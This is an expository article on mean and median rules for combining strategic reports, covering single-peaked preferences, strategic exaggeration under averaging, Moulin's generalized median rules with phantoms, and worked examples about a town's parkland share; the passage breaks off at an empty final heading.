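# Mean and median rules for aggregating many strategic reports

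## Reports, preferences and rules for combining them

Many decisions rest on a single number computed from the reports of several people or machines. Banks quote interest rates, and an agency turns the quotes into a benchmark. Diners score a restaurant, and a website shows the average. An aggregation rule is the procedure that turns the reports into the result. The two best-known rules are the mean, the sum of the reports divided by their number, and the median, the middle report when they are sorted by size. The people reporting often care about the result, and then the choice of rule changes what they report. If none of them cared, choosing between the mean and the median would be a purely statistical question.

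A *sender* is a person or machine that submits a report to be combined with others, such as a bank quoting a rate. A sender's *peak* is the outcome that sender likes best. For example, a resident who would keep 30 per cent of a vacant site as parkland has a peak of 30. Five senders who must settle that percentage, on a scale from 0 to 100, might have peaks of 10, 20, 30, 60 and 90. If they all report truthfully, the mean is 42 and the median is 30. With an even number of senders there are two middle reports, so the designer must decide in advance which one counts, such as always the lower one.

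### What senders want

A sender has *single-peaked preferences* if, on either side of their favourite outcome (the peak), they like outcomes less the farther they are from it. A sender with a peak of 30 prefers 42 to 60, and 20 to 10. The definition doesn't restrict comparisons across the peak, so this sender may prefer 60 to 20 or 20 to 60. The assumption suits many numerical choices. In *Preference Restrictions in Computational Social Choice*, Elkind, Lackner and Peters (2022) give the examples of tax rates, product prices and thermostats, and note that it would be surprising if a politician whose favourite income tax rate is 20 per cent ranked 70 second and 40 third.

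A rule is *strategyproof* if no sender can do better by misreporting, whatever the others report. The mean is not strategyproof, because if the sender at 10 reports 0 instead, the mean drops from 42 to 40, which that sender prefers. The same misreport leaves the median at 30. A rule is *group strategyproof* if no coalition can misreport so that all its members gain. If the senders at 60 and 90 both reported 100, for example, the median would still be 30. For single-peaked preferences the two properties are equivalent, a result that Elkind and colleagues credit to the economist Hervé Moulin (1980).

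An *equilibrium* is a set of reporting strategies in which no sender can gain by changing strategy alone. Suppose the town takes the mean and accepts only reports from 0 to 100. In one equilibrium, the senders with peaks at 10, 20 and 30 report 0, and those with peaks at 60 and 90 report 100. The mean is then 40, and any sender who changed their report would move the mean farther from their own peak. This result happens to be close to the 42 that truthful reports would give, but the town can learn from the reports only which side of 40 each sender's peak is on.

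Strategyproofness guarantees that a sender never does worse by reporting honestly, but it does not guarantee that everyone will be honest in equilibrium, even under the median rule. If all five senders report 70, the median is 70 and no single sender can move it, so this is also an equilibrium, even though the senders at 10, 20 and 30 would all prefer something much lower. *On the implementation of the median* states that the median rule is strategyproof, yet simply asking for peaks and taking their median does not implement it in equilibrium. It proposes taking the median of the different values announced, so that duplicates count once.

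### What senders know

In the park example, each sender knows their own ideal outcome and reports it. The resident at 10 knows that 10 would be best for them without any information from the neighbours. Economists call this private values, and there is no true answer for the reports to estimate.

Each sender may instead hold one piece of information about a common quantity, called the sender's *signal*, such as an engineer's private finding about the risk of a project. The sender's ideal outcome then depends on what the others have found, so the sender does not know their own peak when reporting. *Voting with interdependent values* (Gershkov, Kleiner and colleagues, 2023) gives monetary boards as an example. A regional central bank knows things about the shocks in its own area that the others do not, but because demand spills across borders, shocks elsewhere also change the policy it wants.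 Governments negotiating environmental standards are in a similar position, since global emissions affect each country's environment.

Gershkov and colleagues put both cases on one scale. Each sender's peak is a weighted average:

peak = γ × (own signal) + (1 − γ) × (mean of the other senders' signals)

The weight γ (gamma) runs from 1 down to one divided by the number of senders. At γ = 1 the values are private. At the lower end, which is 0.2 for five senders, everyone would want the same outcome if they could see all the signals. Applying the formula to five signals of 10, 20, 30, 60 and 90 gives these peaks:

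| Signal | Peak at γ = 1 | Peak at γ = 0.6 | Peak at γ = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 | 26 | 42 |
| 20 | 20 | 31 | 42 |
| 30 | 30 | 36 | 42 |
| 60 | 60 | 51 | 42 |
| 90 | 90 | 66 | 42 |

In the middle column the median peak is 36, while the median signal is still 30. A designer who collects signals and takes their median would therefore miss the outcome that the middle sender wants. Intermediate cases are probably common. Grüner and Kiel's *Collective Decisions with Interdependent Valuations* starts from the observation that in many collective decisions the outcomes people want are correlated but not identical, and each person's information bears mainly on their own ideal point and partly on everyone else's. Gershkov and colleagues cite a 2004 study of the committee that sets US interest rates, in which Chappell and co-authors estimated that the chairman put a weight of 0.15 to 0.20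 on his own signal. With twelve members, that is much nearer to common values than to private ones.

Senders can also disagree after seeing all the evidence. A sender's *bias* is the fixed gap between the outcome the sender wants and the outcome the pooled information supports. If the five signals average 42, a sender with a bias of 8 wants 50, and would want 58 if the signals averaged 50. *Rational exaggeration and counter-exaggeration in information aggregation games* (Rausser, Simon and Zhao, 2015) models such senders as members of a corporate board. Each member investigates one aspect of a project, such as revenue, cost or risk, and reports a score. The average of the reported scores sets the level of investment. A member with bias k loses (τ − (m + k))², where τ is the decision and m is the mean of the true scores. All the members agree that m matters, but each knows only one component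 of it. They also know one another's biases, so a supporter of the project expects the sceptics to mark it down and has a further reason to mark it up.

Both situations produce a list of five numbers between 0 and 100, and a reader can't tell from the list whether the 90 is a wish or a piece of evidence. But the standard claim that nobody can gain by lying under the median rule assumes private values, meaning that each sender knows their own peak. We can't take that claim for granted with a panel of experts whose peaks depend on what the others found.

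### Fixed formulas and decision-makers who discount

So far, the reports have been combined by a formula that counts each one at face value. A human decision-maker can instead ask why a sender might have said 90 and adjust the figure downward.

The classic model of such a decision-maker is by Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel (1982), and Rausser and colleagues use it as their point of contrast. A single sender observes the true value and sends a message, and a receiver then chooses the outcome. The receiver wants the outcome to equal the true value, while the sender wants it higher by k. The receiver knows this and corrects for it, which removes the gain from exaggeration but also loses some of the information. Crawford and Sobel found that the sender can convey the exact value only if k is zero. Otherwise, in equilibrium, the sender reveals no more than the interval in which the value lies,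 such as "high" or "low".

Real receivers also discount imperfectly. Vespa and Wilson ran a laboratory version with several senders and several dimensions, where theory allows the receiver to learn everything. The senders exaggerated, and the receivers adjusted using rules of thumb that depended on the senders' biases and were not always rational. Most of the time, the receivers learned only part of the information.

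Fixed formulas are widely used, even though nobody corrects the reports under them. Rausser and colleagues surveyed their use as of 2015. LIBOR, a benchmark interest rate since discontinued, was a trimmed mean (the average left after discarding a set share of the highest and lowest reports) of the rates at which large banks estimated they could borrow. The Baltic Dry Index averaged shipping brokers' answers about the cost of booking cargoes. Yelp and Ratemyprofessors averaged the scores of whoever chose to submit one. The contributors to the two financial benchmarks typically had a stake in the result, and manipulation charges against LIBOR panel members had already led to huge settlements. Even so, the reform proposals being considered at the time included no procedure for inferring what the banks knew from their quotes.

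One reason for using a fixed formula is that the clients of a benchmark or review site expect a passive service. An administrator who adjusted a bank's quote because of a theory about its motives would have to defend that theory. In committees, procedures may require the chair to average the ratings, and board members who disagree about a project would probably also disagree about how much to discount one another's reports. Many senders are also honest. Rausser and colleagues suspect that most people who fill in teaching evaluations or write online reviews don't act strategically, even though they could. These reasons don't favour the mean over the median, which is also a fixed formula and just as easy to publish and check.

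### Why the shape of preferences matters

The Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem, which Allan Gibbard and Mark Satterthwaite proved independently in the 1970s, limits which rules can be strategyproof when senders may have any preferences. It applies to rules that pick a single outcome from people's rankings of the alternatives, without using chance. If at least three outcomes are possible and people may hold any ranking, then either one person dictates the result or somebody, in some situation, can gain by misreporting.

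Suppose three residents choose among parkland shares of 0, 50 and 100 per cent. The first ranks them 100, 50, 0 and the second 50, 0, 100. The third wants a stadium that needs the whole site and thinks half a park is useless, so ranks them 0, 100, 50. Majorities then prefer 100 to 50, 50 to 0, and 0 to 100, which forms a cycle. If the town votes first between 100 and 50, and then between the winner and 0, honest voting selects 100 in the first round and 0 in the second, which is the first resident's worst outcome. If the first resident instead votes dishonestly for 50 in the first round, 50 wins both rounds, an outcome that resident prefers to 0. Elkind and colleagues call such cycles the primary source of paradoxes in voting.

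The circle arises because the third resident likes 50 less than either 0 or 100. If that resident instead had the single-peaked ranking 0, 50, 100, the circle would disappear, and 50 would beat each of the others by two votes to one. Duncan Black, a Scottish economist, established the general result in 1948. If all voters have single-peaked preferences along one line, the peak of the median voter cannot lose a majority vote against any other outcome. Among the five senders in the park example, the median of 30 beats the truthful mean of 42 by three votes to two.

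Black assumed that each member "votes in accordance with his valuation", as Vlek (2009) points out in *Duncan Black*, and was not concerned with lying. He thought single-peaked preferences were natural for numerical quantities such as the legal school-leaving age. But the restriction he introduced also means that the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem does not apply, because the theorem requires every ranking to be possible. When preferences are single-peaked, the median is strategyproof and nobody is a dictator. The mean can still be manipulated, so the restriction makes good rules possible but the designer still has to choose one.

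Preferences are reversed when the facility is a polluting factory, because each resident has a worst location and is happier the farther the factory is from it in either direction. Elkind and colleagues report that every strategyproof rule for such preferences chooses between at most two outcomes, the two ends of the line. Black's result does not extend to alternatives that differ in more than one dimension, as Caplin and Nalebuff (1991) note in *Aggregation and Social Choice*. Their substitute is that, under certain conditions, no rival can defeat the mean voter's favourite outcome if a rival needs a 64 per cent majority.

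### Questions to answer before picking a rule

- Do the senders already know the outcome they want, or would they change their minds on seeing one another's information? If they would, the designer is collecting evidence and should not assume that the usual guarantee for the median applies.
- Are their preferences single-peaked? The person to look for is the one who would rather have either extreme than a compromise.
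- Is the outcome one number, several separate numbers, or shares of a fixed total?
- Who applies the rule? A person with discretion may discount the reports, and the senders will write them with that in mind. A formula will not.
- How many senders have a stake in the result, and how many will report honestly regardless? With a largely honest panel whose reports are merely noisy, precision may matter more than resistance to lying.
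- Can senders coordinate, or can one of them submit several reports under different names? Strategyproofness assumes that each sender has one report.
- What range of reports is admissible? Under averaging, the limits of the scale may be all that stops biased senders from outbidding one another.
- What should the result represent? For the five residents, 30 is the outcome that survives every majority vote, while 42 gives weight to how far away the senders at 60 and 90 are. No theorem about incentives can settle which of those the town ought to want.

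## How averaging rewards exaggeration

In an average of n reports, each sender controls one nth of the result. If one sender raises their report by 10 and nobody else reacts, the mean of five reports rises by 2, and the mean of fifty rises by 0.2. A sender who wants to move the mean by k therefore has to change their report by n times as much:

misreport = n × k

A shift of 2 points takes a misreport of 10 among five senders and 100 among fifty.

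In the park example the truthful mean is 42, and no sender's peak is at 42. If the other four report honestly, each sender can work out the report that would give them exactly what they want:

| Sender's peak | Shift wanted | Misreport needed | Report |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | −32 | −160 | −150 |
| 20 | −22 | −110 | −90 |
| 30 | −12 | −60 | −30 |
| 60 | +18 | +90 | 150 |
| 90 | +48 | +240 | 330 |

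The sender at 90 would have to ask for 330 per cent parkland. None of these reports is a possible percentage, but even a smaller exaggeration moves the mean closer to the sender's peak, so all five senders have a reason to exaggerate as much as the town allows. That includes the sender at 30, whose peak is the median.

The table assumes that the others stay honest. Suppose the town accepts any number and the sender at 90 reports 330. The sender at 10 can then bring the mean back to 10 by reporting −390. The sender at 90 now needs to report 730, the sender at 10 replies with −790, and so on. Each reply is 400 points farther out than the same sender's previous report, five times the 80 points between their peaks.

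Rausser and colleagues call this second motive *counter-exaggeration*, which means exaggerating to cancel out someone else's exaggeration. They give the example of a reputation-management company that advised that the only realistic way to deal with false reviews was to heavily outnumber them with positive ones.

### The park example with limits of 0 and 100

If the town accepts only reports from 0 to 100, the escalation stops at the limits. A sender whose peak is above the result gains by reporting more, so in equilibrium that sender reports 100. A sender whose peak is below the result reports 0. Each report of 100 adds 20 to the mean of five, so we can find the equilibrium by trying every possible number of high reports:

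| Senders reporting 100 | Result | Senders whose peak is above the result |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 5 |
| 1 | 20 | 3 |
| 2 | 40 | 2 |
| 3 | 60 | 1 |
| 4 | 80 | 1 |
| 5 | 100 | 0 |

The first and last columns agree only when the result is 40. That is the equilibrium from the previous section, with reports of 0, 0, 0, 100 and 100.

A sender could report something between the limits only if this brought the result exactly to their own peak, because otherwise they would push farther. With everyone else at the limits, the sender at 30 would need to report −50 and the sender at 60 would need to report 200. The other three would need reports even farther outside the limits, so there is no second equilibrium.

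In an early paper, *Protecting Minorities through Voting Rules*, the economists Régis Renault and Alain Trannoy reported that voters typically take extreme stands when the outcome is the average of their votes. *Protecting Minorities through the Average Voting Rule* (Renault and Trannoy, 2005) showed that the equilibrium outcome is unique and gave a formula for it, which is a median of the kind described in the next section. Renault and Trannoy were interested in minorities who lose every majority vote. In the park example, the two senders at 60 and 90 do better with the 40 that averaging produces than with the median of 30. Renault and Trannoy found that switching to averaging brings the outcome closer to what the minority wants if the minority has enough weight, or if the majority's choice is bad enough for the minority.

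Moderate reports can be dishonest too. Suppose the middle resident's peak were 45 instead of 30. In equilibrium that resident would report 25 and the others would still report 0, 0, 100 and 100, making the average exactly 45. Anyone looking at the five reports would probably think the 25 was the only sincere one.

### Senders who hold evidence

The residents in this calculation know one another's peaks. Rausser and colleagues modelled a corporate board whose members know one another's biases, but each sees only one of the true scores. The scores are drawn independently from the same distribution over a limited range, and the biases all differ and add up to zero. The members report at the same time and face no penalty for a false report, but the board accepts only reports between a floor and a ceiling. As before, a member's loss is the squared distance between the result and that member's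 ideal.

A member who faces no limit then chooses this misreport:

misreport = n × (own bias) + the sum, over the other members, of (expected signal − expected report)

The first term is the n × k from above. The second is counter-exaggeration, which is positive if the member expects the others to understate their scores on balance. The formula follows because, under squared loss, the member does best when the expected result equals their expected ideal. Multiplying both by n turns the averages into sums. The member's own signal appears in both sums and cancels, so the misreport is the same size whatever the signal is, unless the floor or ceiling limits the report.

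We can put numbers on this for a board of five with biases of −4, −2, 0, 2 and 4. Suppose the true scores are equally likely to fall anywhere from 0 to 100, and the board accepts reports in the same range. Solving the model gives these strategies:

| Bias | n × bias | Misreport | Behaviour at the limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| −4 | −20 | −63 | reports 0 for any signal below 63 |
| −2 | −10 | −45 | reports 0 for any signal below 45 |
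| 0 | 0 | 0 | always truthful |
| 2 | 10 | 45 | reports 100 for any signal above 55 |
| 4 | 20 | 63 | reports 100 for any signal above 37 |

The member with a bias of 2 would like the result to be only 2 points too high, and adds 45 points to get it. Ten of those points are n times the bias. The other 35 offset what the member with the opposite bias is expected to take away. (The two members with biases of 4 and −4 cancel each other out.)

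### Why some limit is necessary

Rausser and colleagues proved that if members may report any number, the game has no pure-strategy equilibrium, meaning one in which nobody randomises. A member whose reports never hit a limit can always bring the expected result to their own ideal, but two members with different biases cannot both do this because their ideals differ. So if reports have a floor and a ceiling, however far apart, then in any equilibrium all members except at most one hit the floor or the ceiling with positive probability.

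The argument needs a disagreement that persists whatever the evidence shows. In Grüner and Kiel's model, by contrast, senders differ only in the signals they receive, and before the signals arrive they all want the same thing on average. Rausser and colleagues point out that each of these senders exaggerates but can still expect the result they want, so none has a reason to counter-exaggerate, and an equilibrium exists even without limits on reports.

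Exaggeration may do no harm when all senders have the same bias. *Rational Exaggeration in Information Aggregation Games* (Rausser, Simon and Zhao, 2008), an earlier draft of the same work, considers this case with a formula that already allows for the shared bias. Honest reporting by everyone is then an equilibrium, because the formula gives each sender the outcome they would have chosen with full information. In other equilibria, some senders report too high and others too low, but these errors cancel and the outcome is the same as under honest reporting.

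### What the result loses

Misreporting also does no harm on the five-member board, as long as the limits don't restrict anyone's report. One member adds 45 points whatever the signal, and the member with the opposite bias subtracts 45, so the mean is still correct. Anyone who knew the biases could also work out the 45 points and subtract them.

In Rausser and colleagues' analysis, information is lost only when reports bunch at the limits. The member with a bias of 2, for example, reports 100 after finding either a 60 or a 95, so nobody can tell from the report which it was. A member's expected loss is made up of the square of the gap between the expected result and the member's ideal, plus a part that is the same for everybody and depends on how much the limits cut off, and how unpredictably.

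For the board in the example, the result misses the true mean by about 7 points (root mean square), compared with about 13 if the board ignored all the reports and always chose 50. So the average still contains useful information even when four of the five members exaggerate wildly. Rausser and colleagues prove a related point for boards with mirror-image biases that are not too large. Adding a biased member to investigate an aspect of the project that nobody else has investigated makes the result more accurate, even though that member will misreport.

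On a board with mirror-image biases, widening the scale so that fewer reports hit the limits achieves nothing once the scale covers all the possible true scores. If the board accepted reports from −10 to 110, the member who adds 45 would add 55 instead. Signals above 55 would still lead to reports at the ceiling, and every member's expected loss would stay the same. A scale too short to cover the true scores does harm, because it also cuts off the unbiased member's reports. Rausser and colleagues conclude that the scale should at least cover the true range. In other models, narrowing the scale does help, as a later section discusses.

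This independence from the scale is proved only for certain games, including boards with mirror-image biases, and the park example is not one of them. If the town accepted reports from −100 to 200, the equilibrium reports would be −100, −100, −50, 200 and 200, and the result would fall from 40 to 30. On the wider scale, the resident whose peak is 30 can report a number low enough to bring the result to that peak.

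The mix of biases also matters. Members with larger biases report at the limits more often, which makes the result worse for everyone. But when the board has two camps that are already far apart, making the extremists in each camp more extreme and the moderates more moderate, without changing the camp's average bias, can improve accuracy. This is because once a member is at a limit more than about half the time, less information is lost with each further point of bias than with the one before, so the board gains more from its moderates than it loses from its extremists.

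### Group size

When a single biased sender reports among honest ones, its exaggeration grows in exact proportion to the size of the group, provided the scale has enough room. With several biased senders, exaggeration can grow more or less than proportionally.

Consider a member with a bias of 2 on larger boards, again with mirror-image biases and scores from 0 to 100:

| Members | n × bias | Misreport | Share of signals reported as 100 |
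|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 10 | 45 | 45% |
| 9 | 18 | 60 | 60% |
| 15 | 30 | 77 | 77% |
| 25 | 50 | 100 | 100% |

Here the misreport grows with the square root of the group's size, n. The amount the ceiling cuts off grows faster, averaging n times the bias. With 25 or more members, this sender reports 100 regardless of the evidence.

The misreport grows faster with bias than the simple rule n × k implies. On the board of five, raising this member's bias from 2 to 3 adds about 10 points to the misreport, rather than 5. The member has to add more because the ceiling cuts off part of whatever they add.

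When a scale has a floor but no ceiling, such as a price scale that accepts any report from zero upward, the misreport of the member with the largest positive bias grows faster than n. Rausser and colleagues show that this member gets their ideal result on average, because their report has no upper limit. All the others underreport, including those who would also like the result to be too high. With biases of −4, 0 and 4 and scores from 0 to 100, the top member adds 94 points. On the five-member board above, the same member adds 195. The board has grown by two thirds, but the misreport has more than doubled, because each new colleague also underreports and the top member has to make up for all of them.

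Rausser and colleagues conclude from this that, on a scale with no ceiling, a chair filling the last few seats should pick people whose biases are as close as possible to that of the most biased existing member. Recruiting moderates to balance that member would widen the disagreement that drives the misreporting.

The 2008 draft shows that, in a large enough group, at most one of any two senders whose biases differ by some fixed amount still responds to their own signal. If the sender with the lower bias still responds, the other always reports the ceiling; if the sender with the higher bias does, the other always reports the floor. As the group grows, the fraction of senders whose reports contain any information shrinks to zero, and the result settles at a constant that doesn't depend on anyone's signal. With a floor and no ceiling, that constant is the expected signal plus the largest bias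 in the group. The draft contrasts this with majority votes between two options, where many models predict that a large electorate will choose as it would if all private information were public.

Little is lost in the model itself. If thousands of independent scores come from a known distribution centred on 50, their mean will be very close to 50, so a constant result of 50 is nearly correct. The loss would be serious if the signals clustered around an unknown value. Rausser and colleagues give the example of a museum that asks a panel of experts what a Monet is worth before bidding at auction. If the experts all report one end of the scale or the other, the museum learns how many of them want more Monets, but nothing about the price.

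### Honest senders and other limits

An honest sender adds nothing to the offsetting term in the misreport formula, because their expected report equals their expected signal, but they still count towards n. So a member with a bias of 2 and four honest colleagues needs to add only 10 points to their signal, and gets the result they want unless that signal is above 90.

Honest colleagues don't make two members with opposing biases exaggerate less, though. Suppose three of the five members are honest and the other two have biases of 2 and −2. Each of the two still misreports by 45 points, just as on the fully strategic board, but the result now misses the true mean by about 4 points instead of 7.

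In Beckett's (2013) laboratory experiments on product ratings, participants rated sincerely far more often than self-interest would predict, and when they didn't, they almost always exaggerated. Both kinds of rating were frequent, although neither was in the participants' best interest. Models that allow for mistakes, and for people who overlook how other people's choices reflect their information, fitted the data significantly better than a model of fully rational raters. So the equilibria above are probably a better guide to the direction of misreporting than to its size, at least for casual raters. A bank with a large position tied to a benchmark has more reason to work out which report serves it best.

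The rule also depends on a continuous scale. With a yes-or-no question, a sender can lie but can't choose by how much. If "yes" counts as 100 and "no" as 0, switching one answer among five moves the mean by 20. A sender who wants a shift of 2 would overshoot and does better to answer honestly. Switching helps only when it moves the mean by less than twice the desired shift, which here requires more than 25 senders. Rausser and colleagues describe a 2008 study of polls by Morgan and Stocken in which the risk of overshooting keeps small groups honest but matters less as groups grow.

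Finally, the n × k figure assumes that reports go into a formula that takes them at face value, rather than to a person who discounts them, and that lying carries no penalty. A bank that risks prosecution for a false quote will presumably exaggerate by much less than n times its bias.

### Signs of exaggeration in data

The clearest sign of exaggeration is that many reports fall at the two ends of the scale. On the five-member board, about 43 per cent of all reports would be exactly 0 or exactly 100, although the true scores are spread evenly. In the park example, all five reports are at 0 or 100.

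A pile is not proof. People with strong opinions may be reporting them truthfully, and on a site where anyone can post, they may also be the ones who bother to. Beckett found that participation in the laboratory rose with the extremity of people's valuations, which would fill the ends of the scale without any lying. Several further checks follow from the theory:

- Compare the reports with the senders' known interests. Exaggerators should be at the end that suits them.
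- If the scale has ever changed, see where the pile went. Strategic senders move to the new limit. Someone who honestly thinks the answer is 100 has no reason to report 110.
- If the true values become known later, plot each sender's reports against them. A biased sender's reports should run a constant distance above or below the truth and then go flat at the limit.
- Compare committees of different sizes that do the same work. Bunching should be heavier in the larger ones.

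A member may be exaggerating even if their scores don't pile up at the ceiling. The lone biased member with four honest colleagues adds 10 points to each score but reaches the ceiling only one time in ten, so an auditor would need the later true values to detect the bias.

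## How the median and its generalizations make truthful reporting optimal

Senders can gain by exaggerating when reports are averaged, because any change in a report moves the result. With the median, most reports can change a great deal without moving the result, and a sender who does move it by misreporting moves it away from the value they prefer.

In the park example, the peaks are 10, 20, 30, 60 and 90, and the median is 30. The resident at 10 would like a lower result, but any report of 30 or less leaves the median at 30. A report of 50 raises it to 50, and a report of 70 raises it to 60. So this resident can move the median only by reporting above it, which takes the result farther from 10. The residents at 60 and 90 can only lower the median, which takes it farther from their peaks. The resident at 30 already has the ideal outcome.

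To prove this for any odd number of senders, set one sender's report aside and sort the rest. An even number of reports remains, so there are two middle ones. Call the lower one L and the higher one H. Then:

result = median(own report, L, H)

The sender can bring about any outcome from L to H, but none outside that range. A truthful report produces the sender's peak if that peak lies in the range, and otherwise the end of the range nearer to it. With single-peaked preferences, no other outcome in the range is better for the sender.

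| Sender's peak | Outcomes within reach | Result of a truthful report |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 30 to 60 | 30 |
| 20 | 30 to 60 | 30 |
| 30 | 20 to 60 | 30 |
| 60 | 20 to 30 | 30 |
| 90 | 20 to 30 | 30 |

The argument holds whatever the others report and whatever their reasons, so a sender doesn't need to know or guess anyone else's peak.

For a similar reason, a coalition can't move the median without making at least one of its members worse off. Suppose a coalition raises the median above 30. At least three of the five truthful reports were at 30 or below, and now at most two are. So at least one member with a peak of 30 or less has switched to a report above 30, and that member is worse off. Likewise, a coalition that lowers the median must include someone with a peak of 30 or more, who is worse off. The proof doesn't cover bribes. If the residents at 60 and 90 pay the resident at 30 to report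 60, the median becomes 60.

The same argument works for any *order statistic*, meaning the report at a fixed place in the sorted list, such as the lowest or the second highest. With the others' reports fixed, the outcomes a sender can produce again form a single range, and reporting truthfully gives the sender the outcome in that range closest to the one they prefer. If the town always took the lowest report, the result would be 10, and the resident at 90 could lower it but not raise it.

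### Even numbers of senders

With an even number of reports, the median is usually defined as the midpoint of the two middle ones. This rule is not strategyproof. If two senders have peaks of 0 and 1 and report truthfully, the midpoint is 0.5. The first sender can move it to 0, their peak, by reporting −1 instead.

Averaging the two middle reports gives their senders the same incentive to exaggerate that averaging all reports gives everyone, even when the scale is limited. Suppose a sixth resident joins with a peak of 50. The middle reports are now 30 and 50, and their midpoint is 40. The resident at 30 can report 0, which makes the middle reports 20 and 50 and lowers the result to 35.

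A designer can repair the rule by adding a *phantom*, a fixed extra report chosen before anyone reports. With peaks of 0 and 1 and a phantom at 0.5, the median is 0.5, and it stays there if the first sender reports −1. A phantom at the bottom of the scale always selects the lower of the two middle reports, and a phantom at the top selects the upper one. The phantom must not depend on the reports. If the town moved it to the midpoint of the two middle reports, the original problem would return.

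### Moulin's theorems

A *generalized median rule* takes the median of the senders' reports together with a set of phantoms. In 1980 Hervé Moulin proved that, among rules that use only the senders' peaks, no other rule is both strategyproof and anonymous. (A rule is anonymous if it ignores who sent which report.) For n senders with single-peaked preferences, his results are:

- A rule is anonymous and strategyproof if and only if there are n + 1 phantoms such that the result is always the median of the n peaks and the phantoms. Phantoms may be at plus or minus infinity.
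- A rule is anonymous, strategyproof and Pareto efficient if and only if it has this form with n − 1 phantoms. *Pareto efficient* means that no other outcome would suit somebody better without suiting anybody worse. On a line, this requires the result to lie between the lowest and highest peaks.
- A rule is strategyproof, whether or not it is anonymous, if and only if there is a number a(S) for every group S of senders, including the empty group, such that the result is the minimum, over all groups S, of the larger of a(S) and the highest peak in S.

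Because n + 1 phantoms outnumber the n senders, the result always falls within the phantoms' range. With six phantoms at 50, the five residents would get 50 even if they all wanted 0. That rule is strategyproof, since nobody can influence the result, but it isn't efficient. To guarantee efficiency, the designer has to put one phantom at each end of the scale. Those two cancel out, leaving n − 1 phantoms.

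In the formula without anonymity, a(S) is the result if everyone in S wants the bottom of the scale and everyone else wants the top, as long as adding people to a group never raises its number. Suppose a landowner's report counts twice, three neighbours' reports count once each, and a(S) is 0 for groups with at least three of the five votes and 100 for all other groups. If the landowner's peak is 60 and the neighbours' peaks are 10, 30 and 90, the result is the weighted median, 60. The landowner and either the neighbour at 10 or the one at 30 have three votes together, and the highest peak in that group is 60. Every group with three votes but without the landowner includes the neighbour at 90, so its highest peak is 90.

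A committee of five needs 32 such numbers. If the rule is anonymous, a(S) depends only on the size of S, so six numbers are enough, and these are the n + 1 phantoms. *A unified approach to strategy-proofness for single-peaked preferences* (Weymark, 2011) connects the two formulas by showing how to write the median of 2n + 1 numbers using only minimums and maximums. It also establishes versions of Moulin's theorems for any set of outcomes on the line, such as whole-number scores.

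### Why no other rules qualify, and what later work relaxed

To see why strategyproofness is so restrictive, hold every report fixed except one sender's. Let L be the result if this sender reports the bottom of the scale, and H the result if they report the top. No report can produce a result below L, because a sender whose peak is at the bottom would submit that report instead of the truth. Likewise, no report can produce a result above H. So a sender with a peak below L must get L, and one with a peak above H must get H.

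Suppose the peak p lies between L and H, but the rule returns a number q below p. Some senders with a peak of p prefer H to q, and they would gain by reporting the top. If q were above p, senders who prefer L to q would gain by reporting the bottom. So the rule must return p. The result is the median of the sender's own report, L and H, as with the plain median. Moulin's formulas follow from applying this to every sender.

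This proof assumes that two senders with the same peak always have the same effect on the result. A town vote between 0 and 100 per cent parkland breaks that assumption, because one resident with a peak of 45 might prefer 0 and another might prefer 100. The vote is strategyproof, but it isn't a median of peaks. When only two outcomes are possible, the anonymous strategyproof rules are quota rules, under which one option wins if at least a set number of senders support it. *Anonymity and strategy-proofness on a domain of single-peaked and single-dipped preferences* (Gallo, 2024) combines quotas with phantoms for a facility such as a train station, which commuters want nearby and some neighbours want far away. If the town knows which group each resident belongs to, it can take a median of the commuters' peaks and the phantoms, which are fixed values and may include pairs of adjacent sites.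 If the median is a pair, both groups vote between the two sites, each with its own quota.

Ching and others extended Moulin's analysis to rules that may use the senders' whole rankings. Even with this extra information, an anonymous strategyproof rule must be a median with n − 1 phantoms if it chooses the senders' favorite outcome whenever they share one.

The proof also assumes that preferences can be lopsided, so that some senders at p prefer a distant H to a nearby q. Massó and Moreno de Barreda (2011), in *On Strategy-proofness and Symmetric Single-peakedness*, instead considered senders who care only about distance from their peak. Some rules whose result jumps are then strategyproof too. For example, suppose the shape of the site rules out any share between 40 and 60 per cent, and the town moves the median to the nearest possible share. If the median resident's peak is 45, the result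 is 40. That resident is content if they care only about distance, but if they would rather have too much parkland than too little, they might prefer 60 and report 55.

### Choosing the phantoms

With n − 1 phantoms in increasing order, the k-th phantom is the result when k senders want the top of the scale and the rest want the bottom. A designer can therefore choose the phantoms by deciding what the result should be in each of these cases. Under the plain median of five, the phantoms are 0, 0, 100 and 100, so if two residents want 100 and three want 0, the result is 0.

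For the five residents, different phantoms give these results:

| Aim | Phantoms | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Plain majority | 0, 0, 100, 100 | 30 |
| Lean towards less parkland | 0, 0, 0, 100 | 20 |
| Lean towards more parkland | 0, 100, 100, 100 | 60 |
| Keep 25 unless four of the five agree which way to move | 0, 25, 25, 100 | 25 |
| Keep 25 unless all five agree which way to move | 25, 25, 25, 25 | 25 |
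| Give each resident the same pull | 20, 40, 60, 80 | 40 |

Putting all the phantoms at the two ends selects an order statistic. With j phantoms at the top and the rest at the bottom, the result is the (j + 1)-th lowest report. This is useful when an error in one direction is worse than an error in the other, as with a safety limit.

Phantoms in the interior can make a default harder to leave. Placing 2q − n − 1 phantoms on the default and n − q at each end means that q of the n senders must agree before the result leaves the default, where q is more than half of n. If enough senders agree, the result moves only as far as q of them want to go. For example, if the peaks are 35, 40, 50, 60 and 90, the default is 25 and the threshold is four, the result is 40, because four residents want at least that much.

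If the designer knows roughly how peaks are distributed, the phantoms can also be chosen to make the senders as well off as possible on average. When each sender's loss is proportional to distance, the plain median is best for every set of peaks, because it minimises the total distance. When losses grow with the square of the distance, the truthful mean would be best, but it isn't strategyproof. For independent peaks from a known distribution (and provided the solutions rise with k), the best k-th phantom is the number x that solves:

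k × (average distance above x, for peaks above x) = (n − k) × (average distance below x, for peaks below x)

If peaks are equally likely to fall anywhere from 0 to 100, the solution is x = 100k/n. For five senders this gives 20, 40, 60 and 80. With these phantoms the result differs from the truthful mean by about 6 points (root mean square), compared with about 10 for the plain median. A designer who doesn't know where peaks are likely to fall can't make this calculation and has to choose the phantoms on some other basis, such as a default that people already accept.

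A committee can also reach the same result through a series of votes on whether to go higher, starting at 0. With phantoms at 20, 40, 60 and 80, one supporter is enough to continue up to 20, two are needed between 20 and 40, three between 40 and 60, and so on. In the park example, the process stops at 40 because only two residents want more. *Beyond Outcomes* (Louis, Núñez and Xefteris, 2018) credits Gershkov, Moldovanu and Shi (2017) with showing how quotas of this kind can replace a single simultaneous vote.

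### The link with averaging

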